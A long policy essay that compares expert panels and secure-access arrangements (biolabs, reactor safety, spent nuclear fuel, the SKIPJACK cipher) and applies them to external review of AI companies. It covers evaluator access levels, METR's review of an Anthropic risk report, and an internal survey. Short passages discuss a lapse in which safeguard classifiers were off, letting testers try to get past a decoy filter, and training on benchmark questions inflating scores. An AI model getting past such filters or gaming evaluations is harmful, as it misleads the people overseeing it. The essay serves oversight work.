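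The panel thought the natural-hazard figures were too high. DHS had measured earthquakes by a slow kind of shaking that has little effect on a low building, which inflated the chance of a damaging earthquake perhaps twentyfold. It had also ignored the building's strength and in effect assumed that any wind above a certain speed would release all the virus available. Correcting these mistakes would have made DHS's total even lower, so the panel was not looking only for errors that understated the risk.

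It accepted much of DHS's work, finding that the department had switched to more conventional methods, such as event trees, which trace how one failure leads to another. It also found that the design plans appeared sound, the model of how an epidemic would spread had improved, and the economic methods were appropriate.

But the panel often could not verify the results. DHS had presented its data and methods unevenly, some figures in the text conflicted with those in the tables, and many estimates relied on a single source or on outdated ones. DHS had not properly tested how much its results would change if its assumptions were wrong. For the most dangerous viruses, it had considered only the special risks of working with large animals. It had also relied on outbreak detection and containment plans that did not yet exist.

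The panel concluded that the assessment was still "technically inadequate in critical respects" and gave too little basis for judging the risk. The public radio station KCUR reported the verdict under the title *NBAF's Real Risk Still Anyone's Guess*. The panel's task excluded estimating the risk, so Congress learned that the 0.11% estimate was unreliable but did not get a better one.

### What DHS built

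Congress had required reviews, but neither law required them to be favourable. Another Research Council committee compared the planned laboratory with the alternatives that same year. According to dvm360's *Report proposes two options for Kansas National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility*, the committee considered the design ideal for a single site, though expensive. It also thought a smaller laboratory with partners elsewhere could work, and it rejected keeping Plum Island. DHS broke ground on the power and utility plant in 2013 and on the laboratory in 2015.

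The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which now owns the laboratory, has reported the second panel's findings selectively. Before the handover, USDA's web page *National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility* reported that the 2012 review had found the design to "meet or exceed" modern standards. The page named the risk assessment that the panel had been reviewing but omitted that the panel had found it inadequate. The panel had warned readers to keep its views on the design separate from its views on the risk assessment.

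DHS reported the $1.25 billion National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility complete in May 2022, but it is still not doing the work DHS built it to do. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Suitability of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility's Design* (2026) reports that DHS gave USDA an incomplete record of the tests meant to show that every system works. An outside contractor reviewed that record in 2023 and marked five items as failures, 117 as inconclusive and 57 as missing. USDA still accepted the building in February 2024 because it thought owning it was the quickest way to get it fixed.

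By September 2025, contractors had listed 16 faults that could make the laboratory fail its federal inspection, including problems with room seals and air pressure. USDA had separately found 34 problems with handling animals. One, which it has since fixed, was that nothing kept animals in their pens during cleaning. The first panel had complained in 2010 that DHS had overlooked pen cleaning, but its concern was virus in the air.

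In mid-2026 the laboratory was operating only at the lower two of the four biosafety levels. USDA expected to get permission in spring 2027 for level 3, which foot-and-mouth work requires, and had no date for level 4. These faults don't prove that the second panel was right about the risk, because its task didn't include inspecting a building. But it had cautioned that the risk estimates would hold only if DHS built and ran the laboratory as assumed. The federal registration programme is the protection that has worked so far. Under it, a laboratory can't hold the most dangerous pathogens until inspectors have seen evidence that its systems work.

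### The Boston University laboratory

In Boston, the panel's verdict had more influence because officials could not easily proceed without a sound assessment. Boston University won a federal grant in 2003 to build a laboratory in the South End with a level 4 suite for viruses such as Ebola. NIH, which awarded the grant, judged the risk to the community negligible, and a state agency approved the university's own environmental report.

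Local residents sued in state court in 2005, and residents and public interest groups sued in federal court in 2006. According to NIH's *Final Supplementary Risk Assessment* (2012), a state court ruled the approval arbitrary and cancelled it, and the state's highest court upheld the decision. Massachusetts then wanted an analysis of worse accidents and of other possible sites. NIH drafted one, and the state asked the National Research Council to review it.

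The panel called the draft "not sound and credible," according to the National Research Council's *NIH Draft Report Does Not Adequately Analyze Risks of Biocontainment Laboratory* (November 2007). One of its main objections was to the choice of diseases. CIDRAP News' *Panel faults NIH risk assessment for Boston biodefense lab* (2007) lists the four that NIH had modelled: Ebola, monkeypox, Sabia virus and Rift Valley fever. Most of them pass between people much less readily than airborne diseases do. NIH had found the South End at least as safe as the suburban and rural alternatives, but the choice of diseases made this comparison unreliable. A disease that hardly spreads will cause few cases anywhere, so a crowded neighbourhood will look no more dangerous than a village.

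NIH had chosen the diseases with help from the community. The panel praised NIH for consulting people but thought the resulting list did not address what the state had asked. A developer that lets residents or users pick the scenarios could make the same mistake unless someone checks that the scenarios address the question being assessed.

The panel's chair, John Ahearne, stressed that the panel had judged only the quality of the assessment, not the danger of the laboratory. But one of the laboratory's leading opponents told the *Washington Post* that the panel had largely confirmed what opponents had been arguing for five years. Like these opponents in Boston, officials in Kansas read more into a panel's report than its members had concluded.

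NIH started again in 2008. It appointed its own advisory panel of 16 people, with expertise ranging from biosafety to bioethics, and asked the National Research Council's panel to check the work at several stages. In April 2010 the Council's panel heard the plans and found them suitable. But after seeing the first results in September, it wrote to NIH's director that it could not endorse them as scientifically and technically sound, according to the National Research Council's *Continuing Assistance to the National Institutes of Health* (2010).

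The panel's biggest concern about the data was that NIH's contractors had used expert opinion in place of evidence. The contractors needed to know how much of each pathogen a person has to inhale to become infected, but for most of the 13 pathogens nobody has measured this in people. So they used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see what the others said, and then revise their own. Eight specialists voted in up to three rounds on the doses that would infect 10%, 50% and 90% of people.

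The National Research Council's *Comments on the Report "Expert Consultation on Infectiousness of Organisms"* sets out the panel's objections. The experts' estimates had converged, but that didn't make them right, and the panel received no transcript or summary of the discussion that could explain them. A background table for the experts mixed measurements with other people's opinions. For tularaemia, a bacterial disease, it listed four studies, although the panel knew of 19. The experts had also estimated that groups such as pregnant women and people with HIV might be at most 30% more vulnerable to infection, whereas in one experiment on mice, susceptibility to salmonella had shifted by a factor of 100,000.

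The panel recommended that assessors ask experts for their evidence, not just a number. This approach would also suit AI red-teaming. If a biologist gives a model 2 out of 4 for uplift, the number alone is hard to check, and an outsider could learn much more from the model's answers that the score was based on.

Boston University had a strong reason to want the problem fixed. Jahnke, in *NRC Finds Flaws in Draft of NEIDL Risks*, quotes the university's statement that the permitting "cannot proceed" unless the final report is scientifically sound. The contractors revised their work, and in the National Research Council's *Continuing Assistance to the National Institutes of Health* (2011), the panel judged a nearly finished draft a substantial improvement.

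NIH's final version, published in July 2012, was 2,717 pages long and covered 13 pathogens, including SARS and the 1918 flu, which spread far more easily than most of the original four. NIH considered about 300 possible accidents and analysed a few representative ones in detail. It calculated outbreak sizes only for the four pathogens with enough data, and described the others in words. It kept the expert votes but listed them beside estimates from published research, and used the votes only where the research had no suitable figure. The public saw the section on deliberate attacks only in summary.

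A federal court cleared level 3 work in September 2013 (Barlow, *Higher-Level TB Research to Begin at NEIDL*, 2013). The city's health commission gave final approval for level 4 work in December 2017 (BU Today, *NEIDL BSL-4 Lab Gets Green Light*, 2017). By then the building had stood mostly empty for nine years (The Boston Globe, *BU Lab will Begin Studying Deadly Viruses*, 2017).

The two laboratories had similar panels, but the Boston panel gave its collective view while the contractors could still change course. In Kansas the second panel had to wait until the assessment was finished. A panel that has approved a plan may be reluctant to condemn the results, but the Boston panel was not. The courts made the larger difference, because they had found the earlier Boston studies inadequate. NIH and the university therefore needed a better one, while DHS needed only to submit its assessment.

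Nobody knows how much safer the Boston laboratory became as a result. The new analysis again found the risk to the public very low, but it gave residents a far better argument for that conclusion. The process delayed the university by years.

### The Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis committee

An earlier panel, on nuclear power, led a regulator to disavow a risk estimate it had already published. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, to lead a study of how often reactors would have serious accidents and how many people would die. His team broke each accident into a chain of component failures and human errors, estimated how likely each was, and multiplied the probabilities. The resulting *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, was the first to assess a whole nuclear plant this way. It put the chance of a core melting at about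 one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

The executive summary compared this risk with more familiar ones. In a well-known chart, 100 reactors looked about as dangerous to the public as falling meteorites. Supporters of nuclear power used the comparison widely. Representative Morris Udall, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for nuclear energy, pressed for an independent review. In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over reactor safety, appointed a panel to conduct one.

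Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, chaired the group of seven. He had already led an American Physical Society study of reactor safety that criticised a draft of Rasmussen's work. The other members included Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist and frequent critic of the nuclear industry, and a scientist from the electricity companies' research institute. A verdict is harder to dismiss as partisan when people with such different views agree on it.

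The Lewis committee reported in September 1978. It praised the study's method and thought regulators should use it more. But the committee could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, because it found errors in both directions and could not weigh them against each other. It was sure only that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty. It also called the study "inscrutable," because readers could hardly follow a calculation from beginning to end, and said the executive summary described the contents poorly.

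In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. Ten weeks later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American power reactors had run for fewer than 1,000 reactor-years by then, so the chance of such an accident so early was under 5% by the study's figure. The accident supports the committee's doubts, though one accident can't prove that the figure was wrong.

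The accident also showed why the committee had been right not to reject the whole study. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and operator mistakes contributed more to the risk. Three Mile Island began with a stuck valve and operators who misread the situation. The commission used the study's method much more after the accident. A risk assessment can rank dangers correctly even when its estimate of the total risk is unreliable, so a panel is more useful if it judges the ranking and the total separately.

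### Panels that cover biology and AI

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) is a standing board that the US government created in 2004 to advise on dual-use research. Its recommendations, including those on funding for gain-of-function research, are not binding.

The best-known case before the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity involved confidential evidence. In 2011 the board read two unpublished papers on making bird flu spread between ferrets, one from Ron Fouchier's laboratory in the Netherlands and one from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin. It recommended that the journals leave out the details someone would need to repeat the work. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions, heard a classified briefing, and voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's in full.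 Both papers appeared that year.

The board had to judge named scientists' work, and it saw all of that work. AI companies rarely give outsiders that much access. The board also changed its advice within four months, partly because Fouchier had clarified that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air did not die. A board that meets repeatedly can correct itself. But this board covers life sciences research and has no role in deciding whether a company's language model has crossed a threshold.

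The National Academies have applied their usual process to AI and biology. In 2023 President Biden ordered the Department of Defense to commission a study, which the Academies published as *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* in March 2025. The panel concluded that AI tools could already help design simple biological molecules, including toxins, but that no available tool could design a new virus. It saw the shortage of suitable data as the main obstacle and advised the government to watch for new datasets that might remove it.

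Part of that conclusion was out of date within six months. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research nonprofit, reported that they had used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of them worked. These viruses are much simpler than those that infect people, so the panel's broader caution may still have been right. But a report that takes a year or more to write will describe an older generation of AI than the one in use when it is published.

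The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, has a different kind of panel. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report, and about 100 experts contribute. Around 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD have nominated people to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in. They published full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates in between because yearly editions were too infrequent.

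The report summarises published research and makes no policy recommendations. It discusses particular companies' models, but the panel has to rely largely on what those companies disclose. If every developer left the same detail out of its system cards, the panel would have trouble noticing.

The European Union has given its panel more authority. Under the AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission sought up to 60 members, who must be independent of AI developers and protect confidential information. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert" that names the developer and gives reasons.

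The Commission can then demand documents, test the model, or require the company to reduce the risk. It can also appoint panel members to run the tests. The panel can't order a company to hand over evidence, but it can ask the Commission to demand evidence the panel needs for its work. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models in August 2026.

| Panel | Can it see confidential evidence? | Can it judge a named company's model? |
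|---|---|---|
| NSABB | Yes, on biological research | No |
| National Academies study of AI and biology | Possible under the Academies' rules, but the study drew mainly on open research | No, it judged types of tool |
| *International AI Safety Report* panel | It has no power to demand any | It can comment on published results, but gives no verdict on whether a model is safe |
| EU scientific panel | Yes, if the Commission obtains it | Yes, through an alert, but the Commission decides what to do |

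Only the EU panel could consider a question like whether Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-2, and it would apply the EU's legal tests, not Anthropic's threshold. Speed would be a problem for any of the panels. The second Kansas panel had four months to review one finished assessment, and the panel itself called that short. At that pace, Anthropic would have replaced a model by the time a panel reported on it. Like public consultation, panel review is better suited to the parts of an assessment that carry over from one model to the next, such as the definition of a threshold, the tests and the assumptions about attackers. A smaller group that already knows these parts could then check each new model.

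## Secure access in chemical safety, nuclear safety and cryptography

The panels in Kansas and Boston could publish most of the problems they found. When publishing the evidence would be dangerous, a company or agency can instead offer secure access, which lets chosen outsiders see confidential material under rules on what they may take away or publish. The US government has tried this with chemical plants, nuclear fuel and a secret cipher. Five questions cover most of how these arrangements work.

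| | Chemical reading rooms | Spent-fuel study | SKIPJACK review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may enter? | Anyone with photo identification | 15 experts assembled by the National Academies | Five experts who accepted a government invitation |
| What do they see? | Accident estimates for the plants they ask about | Classified security studies, with gaps | The whole cipher and the government's tests of it |
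| What may they take out? | Handwritten notes | A classified report and a public version | Their conclusions, but not the cipher's design |
| Who edits the result? | Visitors write their own notes | The panel, after negotiating with the regulator | The five experts, within secrecy rules |
| What does the public learn? | Online, whether an address is within reach of a release | Every finding, some of them reworded | That the cipher is strong |

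Secure access has worked if the outsiders got an error corrected, and if everyone else had good reason to believe the public summary.

### Reading rooms for chemical plants

US plants that hold large amounts of toxic or flammable chemicals must give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a risk management plan that includes estimates of how far a release could spread and what it could reach. The first plans were due in June 1999, and the law originally made them public so that residents could discuss safety with nearby plants. EPA proposed posting the accident estimates online, but critics feared that a national database would help terrorists choose targets. That August, Congress restricted access to the estimates in the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999). The Act also required the government to assess both the added risk of terrorism from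 disclosure and the pressure disclosure puts on plants to become safer.

The government opened 55 reading rooms around the country. EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)* sets out the rules. Visitors must show photo identification and sign a sheet. They may read paper copies and take notes, but they may not photocopy anything. They can look up to ten plants a month anywhere in the country, plus every plant that could affect the area where they live or work, if they can prove their address. Most rooms require an appointment and a list of plants several days ahead, so staff can have the pages printed and delivered.

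The monthly limit probably does more for security than the ban on copying. About 15,000 plants had to file plans, according to ISHN's *EPA wants to revise risk management plans*, so one person reading ten a month would need 125 years to see them all. But an attacker who has already picked a plant needs only one visit. When the rules came out, an analyst at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objected in *EPA Issues Worst Case Scenario Regulations* that staff did not have to record who had visited and that nothing stopped visitors from posting what they had read. Some information was also available without a visit. Companies had evidently described worst cases in the public summaries of their plans, because EPA later proposed removing those details.

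Very few people use the rooms. EPA's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information*, a 2025 request to renew the scheme's paperwork, reports 36 visits from 2022 to 2024, apparently all to the agency's headquarters in Washington. EPA had earlier asked several of the state and local agencies that may also show people the data, and none had recorded a visitor. But it expects about 322 inquiries a year to an online tool that shows whether an address is within reach of a release. EPA thinks a Right-to-Know website has made most visits unnecessary. That may be true, but the figures would look the same if people wanted the estimates but didn't think they were worth an appointment and a trip.

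According to a summary by Primatech, a safety consultancy, apparently from the run-up to EPA's 2024 safety rule, the agency itself did not consider reading rooms a realistic way for the public to get information. It wanted residents to be able to compare plants and see the combined risk from several of them, and intended to publish everything in the plans except the restricted accident estimates.

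In January 2025, EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information* offered an online tool with each plant's chemicals, accident history and emergency plans. The 2026 version of the page instead lists the reading rooms first. In February 2026, EPA proposed cutting back the 2024 rule, including its provisions on public information (*Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, 2026).

The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, commented that too much transparency could help terrorists and hostile states choose which infrastructure to attack. The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI, 2026), a research group that tracks the removal of government data, objected that EPA had not justified the limits and pointed out that EPA had made it harder for the public to comment on the proposal by removing information. The official agenda from OMB, the White House budget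 office, lists the rule as a proposal. The 1999 Act still restricts the accident estimates, whatever EPA decides.

There is no sign that a visitor to a reading room has ever got a plant to correct its estimate. EPA counts visits but doesn't track errors, so a correction could have gone unrecorded. The rules make one unlikely, though, because a resident who suspects a mistake can't copy the calculation to show an engineer, and nobody at the plant has to answer questions about it. Anyone who doubts the online tool can read the original estimate, which is more than most secure access allows. The public would have better reason to rely on that check if more people used it, but only about a dozen a year do.

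### The spent-fuel study

Nuclear fuel stays hot and radioactive long after it leaves the reactor. Power plants cool it in pools of water for about five years, and can then move it to dry casks, heavy containers cooled by air. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, some independent analysts argued that plants had packed the pools so densely that if an attack drained one, the metal casing around the fuel might catch fire and spread radioactive material.

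Congress asked the National Academies to study the danger and produce a classified report within six months and an unclassified summary. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose analyses the panel would be judging, paid for the work. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported that the 15 members included a former NRC division director and experts in heat transfer, ballistics and terrorism. The panel agreed unanimously that draining a pool could start a fire that released a large amount of radioactivity. It recommended spreading the hottest fuel more evenly around each pool, which plants could do quickly and cheaply, and providing water sprays that would still work after the building was damaged.

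The panel delivered its classified report in July 2004 without having seen everything it had asked for. In the public version, the National Research Council's *Safety and Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage* (2006), the members explained that some information had been difficult or impossible to get, including details of the attack that plants must be able to repel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted in January 2005 that the panel needed more information and supplied it in February, seven months after the classified report. Another Academies panel, on transporting nuclear waste, could not fully consider terrorism because some of its 16 members lacked security clearances, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Terror threat not weighed in assessing nuke waste*.

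In November 2004 the Academies asked the NRC to review a proposed public version of the study. The NRC decided that the drafts it received were "inappropriate for public release." In March 2005, while the study was still secret, it sent Congress an unclassified rebuttal. The NRC (2005) called some of the panel's scenarios unreasonable and said that some recommendations "lacked a sound technical basis." The study's director complained that the rebuttal gave an incomplete and inaccurate account of the findings, but the public could not compare it with the study. The campaign group NC WARN argued in *Coalition Decries Withholding of Report Damaging to Nuclear Industry* (2005) that the pools could not be as "robust" as the NRC claimed if publishing a study of them was so dangerous.

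The two staffs met on 30 March and settled the matter, and the Academies published the public version on 6 April. It included all the findings and recommendations, some slightly reworded, and the panel vouched for it as an accurate summary. A month later the NRC's chairman, Diaz (2005), told a congressman that the public version contained the "vast majority" of the information in the version the Academies had submitted for review. The panel had taken six months to do the study, and the public waited almost nine more to read it, although on Diaz's account most of the information had been safe to publish all along.

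The panel's influence is harder to judge. The NRC agreed that each plant needed its own analysis and expected to finish these analyses by mid-2006. After the panel called its heat calculations simplistic, the NRC ran more detailed ones and said they confirmed the originals. In July 2004, the month the panel reported, the NRC also advised plants about rearranging their fuel. But the NRC maintained that it had already started or planned most of this work, and its first orders on cooling the pools after an attack do date from February 2002.

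The NRC did not change its position on other points. The panel wanted an independent organisation to assess security at the plants, but the NRC replied that its own inspector general, its advisory committees and Congress's auditors already did such work. They also disagreed about which attacks to study. The panel favoured the worst physically possible attack of each kind, because this would put an upper limit on the damage. The NRC preferred scenarios it considered realistic, based on past attacks and judgements about what terrorists could do, and thought extreme cases would mislead people about the risk. AI developers face the same choice when they decide how skilled and well funded a hypothetical attacker should be.

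Outsiders had fairly good reason to trust the public version. A varied panel had written it, the NRC could delay it but had not removed any of the findings, and the NRC's objections could be read alongside it. *Taking a Look at an Independent Review of Spent Fuel Pool Safety* (Burnell, 2016) describes how Congress had the Academies study the subject again after the Fukushima accident in Japan, partly to follow up the 2004 recommendations. Secrecy also caused trouble inside the NRC, which can't give reviewers a study it has lost track of. In 2012 the GAO, Congress's auditors, recommended that the NRC set up a way to locate all its classified studies of spent fuel.

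### The SKIPJACK review

In April 1993 the White House announced a system for encrypting telephone calls and data that would still let the police listen in. It relied on the Clipper chip. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it, an arrangement known as key escrow. The chip would send extra data with every call, and police with legal authority could use both halves of the key with that data to unlock the conversation.

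The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had designed the chip's cipher, SKIPJACK, and kept it secret. Cryptographers usually trust a cipher only after others have spent years trying to break it in public. As a substitute for that public testing, the government invited 11 outside experts to examine SKIPJACK and report publicly, provided they got security clearances and did not reveal how it worked, but six declined.

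The other five first met on 21 June 1993 and reported on 28 July. Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) explained in *SKIPJACK Review* that the cipher's designer took them through every feature and that the head of the NSA's evaluation team described the attempts to break it. The reviewers also ran their own tests on an NSA supercomputer, and NSA staff helped program the tests.

The reviewers concluded that nobody was likely to break SKIPJACK by trying every possible key. Its keys were 80 bits long, against 56 for DES, the standard civilian cipher of the time, so an attacker had 2^(80 − 56) = 2^24, or about 17 million, times as many keys to try. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, it would be 24 × 1.5 = 36 years before searching for a SKIPJACK key cost as little as searching for a DES key did in 1993. Outsiders could check this reasoning because it depends only on key length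 and the assumption about costs.

Outsiders could not check the other main conclusion, that there was no significant risk of a shortcut, and even the five experts could not check it fully. An evaluation on the NSA's scale would have taken many years, so they concentrated on reviewing how the NSA had done its evaluation. An anonymous critic, in a mailing-list post titled *technical review of the Slipjack algorithm*, asked whether any of the five was a codebreaker, since designing ciphers and attacking them are different skills. One reviewer, David Maher, was also working on AT&T's secure telephone, which was going to use the chip.

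The NSA published SKIPJACK in 1998, which let other cryptographers try to break it. Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir soon found a shortcut that worked against 31 of its 32 steps. It did not work against all 32, so the reviewers were right that the cipher was sound, but its safety margin was thinner than their report suggested.

### What Matt Blaze found

Brickell and colleagues put off judging the rest of the system because the government was still designing parts of it. They promised a final report, but none seems to have appeared. Matt Blaze, a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, examined the rest of the system first, and later told the story in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze 2011). After an NSA briefing, Blaze and a colleague posted a factual summary online. The NSA then invited Blaze to its headquarters and gave him samples of a newer device that used the same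 escrow system. It asked him only to play with the device and perhaps find interesting uses for it, and agreed that he could publish the results.

Most critics asked political questions, such as whether to trust the government with the keys, or technical questions that nobody could answer without secret information. Blaze instead examined the device to find out what stopped people from using the strong cipher while withholding the data the police needed. He found the safeguard so weak that two people could have a conversation the police could not decrypt, even with both halves of the key.

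Blaze's result undermined one argument for secrecy. The five experts had written that SKIPJACK had to stay classified partly because someone who knew the design could build devices that worked with official ones but blocked police access. Blaze got the same result without a clearance and without knowing how the cipher worked.

Blaze sent the NSA a draft in April 1994, and The New York Times (1994) put the story on its front page that June. NIST, the government's standards agency, replied in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that the flaw did not affect users' privacy, as Blaze himself had said. NIST added that his method was too slow for ordinary telephone calls and that there were easier ways to avoid a wiretap. These points were reasonable, but NIST also wrote that government researchers had known, and accepted, that a determined user could defeat police access. If so,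 the reviewers' public report did not mention it.

The government gave up on key escrow by the end of the decade. Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened this, but that the scheme would have failed anyway. In his view, it needed expensive chips when software could encrypt for almost nothing, and a central store of keys would have attracted thieves. His finding corrected the public's understanding of the system, but its effect on the outcome is less clear.

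The five reviewers did their job competently but missed the flaw because of their remit. They had warned that the security of communications depended on the whole system, but readers could easily mistake their favourable report on the cipher for one on Clipper. Anyone commissioning a panel should ask what readers will think its verdict covers, then either widen the remit to match or limit the announcement to what the panel reviewed.

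Blaze was only partly an uninvited tester, though people often cite him as an example of what such testers can find. The NSA gave him the device, and he worked for the company selling the telephone. But he chose his own question and had no secrets to keep, so he could show other people exactly what he had done. The reviewers had seen far more than he had, but the public had to take their word for most of what they found.

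### How far these cases apply to AI

AI models change much faster than fuel pools. Anthropic has recently replaced a model every ten to twelve weeks, and at that rate it would replace three or four during a nine-month argument over publication. The Academies and the NRC were still arguing about what was too sensitive to publish after the study was finished. An AI developer and its reviewers would do better to agree before the review starts on what can be published, when objections are due, and who will settle disputes.

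Reading-room rules also suit information about chemical plants better than information about biology. A ban on copying protects a large collection, because nobody can memorise the accident estimates for 15,000 plants. It does little to protect dangerous information that is short enough to remember, such as the step that makes a biological method work. For that, a company has to rely more on choosing trustworthy visitors, or show them less.

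Someone who questions a model without its usual safeguards may get a dangerous answer that nobody at the company has seen, whereas the NRC knew what was in its documents before it decided who could read them. The company can record the sessions to guard against this, but it will then know what its critics are looking for before they publish. Test questions need protection for a different reason, since a model that has seen them in training can score well without having the ability they are meant to measure.

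AI reviewers could easily repeat the SKIPJACK reviewers' mistake. A panel that saw every result of Anthropic's biological tests could have judged its models' abilities correctly without learning that the classifiers were off on the contractor platforms for eleven months. The panel's remit would have to include the safeguards in use. Developers could also do as the NSA did when it gave Blaze a working device. They could set up a filter that blocks a harmless topic in the same way the real one blocks weapons, and let anyone try to get past it. Getting past the substitute would not prove that the real filter was weak, but testers could publish everything they did without telling anyone how to make a weapon.

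## External review of AI companies' confidential evidence

AI companies keep much of the evidence about their models' risks confidential, including unreleased versions of the models, staff surveys, incident reports and logs of what the models did. They now let a few outside organisations examine some of it and publish a judgement. The value of that judgement depends on what the reviewers could see and whether they could publish it even if the company disliked it.

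### Five levels of access

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by GovAI researchers, points out that most outside evaluators have tested models remotely, before release. Evaluators can learn a good deal from this about what a model can do, but much less about how the company uses and guards it.

| What the reviewer gets | Claims the reviewer can check | What the reviewer can still miss |
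|---|---|---|
| The released product | Whether the safeguards stop ordinary users from getting dangerous help | What the model could do for someone who got past them |
| A pre-release model with its filters off | How capable the model is, before the company releases it | Abilities that the model refuses to show |
| A model without safety training | Close to the full extent of its abilities, given enough time and skill | Whether the safeguards on the real product work |
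| Internal documents and staff | Whether the company's conclusions follow from its evidence | Anything the staff don't know or didn't write down |
| Live systems, from inside the company | Whether safeguards run where and how the company says they do | Anything outside the agreed scope |

Companies usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests and run separate filters that block requests or answers. Either safeguard can make the model seem to know less than it does. On a SecureBio test about especially dangerous human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions, but on the few it answered, it scored higher than the much newer GPT-5.5 did on the test. Those few may have been the easier ones, so the score doesn't show how much Opus 4 knows. Testers who want to know how well the public is protected, however, need the finished product with all its safeguards on.

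Documents and interviews help reviewers assess claims that testing the model can't settle, such as claims about how closely a company monitors its own use of AI. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, it also drew on an internal criticism of the report, written answers, and interviews with key employees. But reviewers who rely on documents can miss what those documents leave out, such as the contractor platforms that Anthropic overlooked in its February 2026 report.

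A reviewer may have access to all of a company's internal documents but not to the model, or to the model but not to the people who built it. Some reviewers also want access to the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, so that they can retrain it to see what it is capable of. But anyone who broke into their connection might be able to steal the model.

### METR's review of the automated-research section

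The best-documented review of a company's written argument concerns Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. One section covered the risk of AI automating research in fields such as weapons or AI itself, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats as a possible threat to international security. Anthropic judged the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or any weaker Claude model causing a catastrophe by automating research to be very low. It argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace even its entry-level researchers. Most of its automated tests had become too easy to show this, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

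METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* began on 6 March, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a confidential supplement. The supplement contained an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the survey questions, and details of Anthropic's follow-up with respondents. METR also had material from an earlier review, including the text of five redacted passages and answers to more than two dozen questions. It could ask Anthropic's staff further questions in a shared chat channel, and it had tested Opus 4.6 for other purposes.

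METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and finished reviews on 27 April, then published the reviews in May. This two-month process was quick compared with the panels in Kansas and Boston, but by then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

In the updated version of its review, METR rated each main claim in up to three ways. For adequacy of information, it asked whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly or left ambiguities that it could easily have cleared up. For analytical rigour, it asked whether the reasoning supported the claim and whether Anthropic's confidence matched the evidence. It then said whether it agreed with the claim, taking into account any other evidence it had.

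| Anthropic's claim, in brief | Information | Rigour | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Sufficient | Significant issues | Yes |
| That is enough to treat the risk from automated research as low for now | Not rated | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe by this route is very low | Sufficient | Significant issues | Yes |
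| It would still be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Not rated | Sufficient | Yes |
| If Anthropic becomes less sure of the model's limits, its reports must become more thorough | Not rated | Sufficient | Yes |

METR calls an issue "significant" if it adds real uncertainty without overturning the report's main conclusion, and "critical" if it would make METR disagree with that conclusion. METR found no critical issues, but said it might have if it had known only what Anthropic told it. Because the ratings partly reflect evidence from elsewhere, they make Anthropic's argument look stronger than METR thought it was.

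### What was wrong with the survey

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)." If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, Anthropic would have got the same result as if they had all thought it was zero. Surveying a thousand employees would not have fixed this, which is probably why METR treated the small sample as a minor issue and the wording of the answers as a significant one.

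Five of the 16 respondents did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed people hard, and rated the issue as minor. That seems lenient, because nearly a third of the sample had given an inconvenient answer, and a company that questions just those people can only make its result more reassuring.

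The survey's wording may also have influenced employees' answers. Employees read in the title and opening lines that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level. The key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

Even a neutral survey might not have helped much, because people are poor judges of how AI affects their own work. METR had learned this from a 2025 randomised trial, in which experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them about 19% slower. METR especially doubted that employees could guess the most a model could do when they had spent little time with it.

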